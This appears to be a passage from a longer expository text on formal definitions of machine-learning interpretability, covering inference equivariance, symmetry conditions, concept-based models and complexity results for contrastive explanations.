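Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, call a model interpretable to a user if the user's own reasoning always leads to the same result as the model's. Let *m* be the model, *h* the user's way of making predictions, and *τ* a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The condition, which they call *inference equivariance*, is that for every possible input *x*,

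*h*(*τ*(*x*)) = *τ*(*m*(*x*)).

They draw this as a square. The model's input is at the top left and its output at the top right, with the user's version of each underneath. We can go across and then down by running the model and translating its output, or down and then across by translating the input and having the user make the prediction. If both routes always give the same result, the diagram *commutes* and the model is interpretable to that user.

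Their example is a model with two features and one output, none of which has a name:

| Object | *X*₁ | *X*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero in another colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One in another colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we translate *X*₁ as "is a one", *X*₂ as "is red" and the output as "is even". For the zero that isn't red, the model outputs 1, which translates as "even". If we instead translate the features, we get "not a one, not red", from which we conclude that the digit is a zero and therefore even. Both methods give the same answer, as they do for the other two rows.

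The table leaves out the red one. If the model's output for it were 1, the square would fail to commute even though all three rows pass. A guarantee therefore requires checking every possible input, and each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible 10-by-10 images made of black or white pixels. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

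Barbiero and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model describe each input with a few *concepts*, such as "one" and "red", and make its prediction from those alone. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, so somebody could check the step from concepts to prediction in full. The earlier step, from picture to concepts, is still unmanageable to check, because somebody would have to confirm that the model recognises a "one" in every picture that a person would call a one.

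### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

Researchers can test this definition on people, which gives it a clear advantage over the complexity-based ones. Forward simulation, in which participants guess a model's output, checks whether the square commutes for a sample of inputs. Barbiero and colleagues also treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so a model can be partly interpretable to someone who predicts its output correctly for only some inputs.

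A user can predict a model perfectly and still be wrong about how it works. If the four animals in Miller's table are the only possible inputs, someone who goes by eyes and wings will match the three-step classifier every time, even though the classifier never checks wings. Checking all 72 combinations would expose this mistake. It would not expose a mistake about the order of the steps, because the order can change without affecting any prediction, as in the book-reading tree.

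Barbiero and colleagues say their definition of interpretability covers the existing informal ones, including Miller's, which is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Covering Miller's definition requires more than correct predictions, so they try to do it by also checking the concepts and parameters that directly determine the output.

A translation can also be wrong even when every prediction is correct. In another of their examples, the model's concepts have the Latin names *nulla* (none) and *unum* (one), but the model swaps them, marking zeros as *unum*. If we translate *unum* as "zero", the square commutes and every prediction about even numbers is correct. But anyone who read *unum* as "one" would badly misunderstand the model. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*, and ruling it out requires information beyond the predictions.

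Explanations from a simpler stand-in model, such as a local foil tree, need two squares, one connecting the original model to the stand-in and one connecting the stand-in to the user. Both are necessary because a user may understand the tree perfectly even when it misdescribes the model.

### Adding more conditions

By 2026, the same researchers had concluded that being able to predict a model's output is essential but not enough. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, propose four conditions. They call these *symmetries*, a term from mathematics for properties that stay the same when something else changes:

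- *Inference equivariance*: the user can predict the output.
- *Information invariance*: the model keeps only the information it needs for the task.
- *Concept-closure invariance*: the model's concepts apply to the same things as the user's.
- *Structural invariance*: the model has a form that the user can reason about.

They illustrate the last one with a model whose output is most likely to be 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student who can only think in weighted sums can't represent this model. The score would have to be above some threshold when only one input is 1, and below it when neither or both are. But in a weighted sum, the scores for the two single-input cases add up to the same total as the scores for "neither" and "both", so this is impossible. A researcher who can also think in nonlinear formulas can represent the model, so it is interpretable to the researcher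 but not to the student.

The mathematics is right, but the student in the example is unrealistic, because anyone can remember "exactly one of the two". To apply the condition to real people, we need to know which forms of reasoning they can manage, and Barbiero and colleagues take that as given.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) derives three requirements for interpretability from assumptions about the user. It assumes that the user has a fixed vocabulary, gives each word a meaning and has limited time to think. The model must then use the user's concepts in the same way the user does, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in a way the user can follow. The paper compares changing the assumptions to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry.

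Linear models and decision trees fail all three requirements by default in their comparison of methods, because nothing in these models ensures that the features mean anything to a person. A tree that checks legs and eyes could pass, while one that checks individual pixels would not. Both trees do equally well under Barceló and colleagues' definition, which doesn't depend on what the features stand for. The two families of definitions therefore differ on the models that people most often call interpretable.

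The requirements can also be used as measurements. For the second requirement, Barbiero and colleagues calculate a score from 0, when the output depends only on the stated concepts, to 1, when it doesn't depend on them at all. The score was consistently above 0.8 for the reasoning that the language model Qwen2.5 writes out alongside its answers. Steerling-8B, a language model designed around labelled concepts, scored far better. Its output depended almost entirely on about 500 of its roughly 33,000 concepts, though 500 is still too many for a person to follow.

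The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. Its evidence doesn't fully support this. In tests on small language models trained on simple stories, a model that predicted text from concepts alone did far worse than an ordinary one. Adding a second channel for other information closed most of the gap, and the researchers designed this channel so that the concept-based part could still be separated out. But when they switched the channel off, performance fell to about that of the concept-only model. The more accurate model therefore still depended on information that the user's concepts didn't cover.

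### A definition with a blank for the user

Kevin Murphy writes in his 2023 machine-learning textbook that there is no universal mathematical definition of interpretability "and there never will be". Barbiero and colleagues reply that this describes the current state of the field, and that a small set of principles can unify the properties people have listed. Three of their four symmetries refer to the user, so in their view a universal definition can still depend on the person and the task.

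The reply answers one reason for Murphy's view. "Taller than" is well defined even though nobody is taller until we say than whom, and interpretability can likewise depend on a user without being vague. But such a definition doesn't classify any model until the user is specified. Barbiero and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, in principle, any function is interpretable. This follows from their equation, because if *h* is an exact copy of the model and *τ* changes nothing, the two sides are always equal. An enormous neural network is therefore interpretable to a user who could do all its calculations.

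How strict the definition is depends almost entirely on how the user is described. It excludes no models if an imaginary user is enough, but for a particular user it excludes many, possibly every model with more than a few dozen features, because people are slow and make mistakes. The later conditions help because they require the user's abilities to be stated in advance.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* sensibly separates what can be proved from what must be tested. Given a set of assumptions about the user, whether a model meets the requirements is a mathematical question that needs no experiment, but choosing those assumptions requires evidence about people. A proof can therefore show that a model is interpretable for a user with a certain vocabulary and certain limits, but only an experiment can show that nurses or loan applicants are such users.

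### Where the foil and the listener's purpose come in

Barceló and colleagues' models have only two outputs, so when a user asks why the answer was yes, the only possible foil is no. With more classes, the smallest change that alters the prediction may lead to a class the user never asked about. Geibinger and colleagues address this by including the foil in the problem definition. For models written as logical formulas, the basic contrastive problems they define are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, the same complexity class as finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network.

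One problem in the complexity approach is to find a *minimal separator* between two whole classes, the shortest statement that is true of everything in one class and nothing in the other. In the three-step arthropod classifier, "five eyes" separates Fly from Beetle and "a stinger" separates Bee from Fly. The approach can therefore handle foils quite naturally, as long as the user supplies them.

Inference equivariance doesn't include a foil because it doesn't involve a why-question. Someone could meet Barbiero and colleagues' first condition, and so be able to predict the output for any input, yet still be unable to say why the model didn't give the answer they expected. They could try different inputs until the foil appears, but Barceló and colleagues show that finding the smallest change that would alter a neural network's answer is NP-complete, even though running the network on one input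 is quick.

The symmetries paper includes counterfactual questions, in which the user changes a concept and sees what the model would have predicted. This answers "What if the animal had six legs?", but the user must already suspect that the legs matter.

Neither family of definitions represents what the listener already knows, which Miller's causal model uses to shorten an answer. The complexity-based definitions handle the listener's purpose better, because people with different aims can choose different questions. A loan applicant may want the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, while a regulator may want to know whether the bank's model ever uses an applicant's sex. *Additive Models Explained* shows that a computer can answer the applicant's question quickly for an additive model whose features each have a short list of possible values. The regulator's question about the same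 model is coNP-complete.
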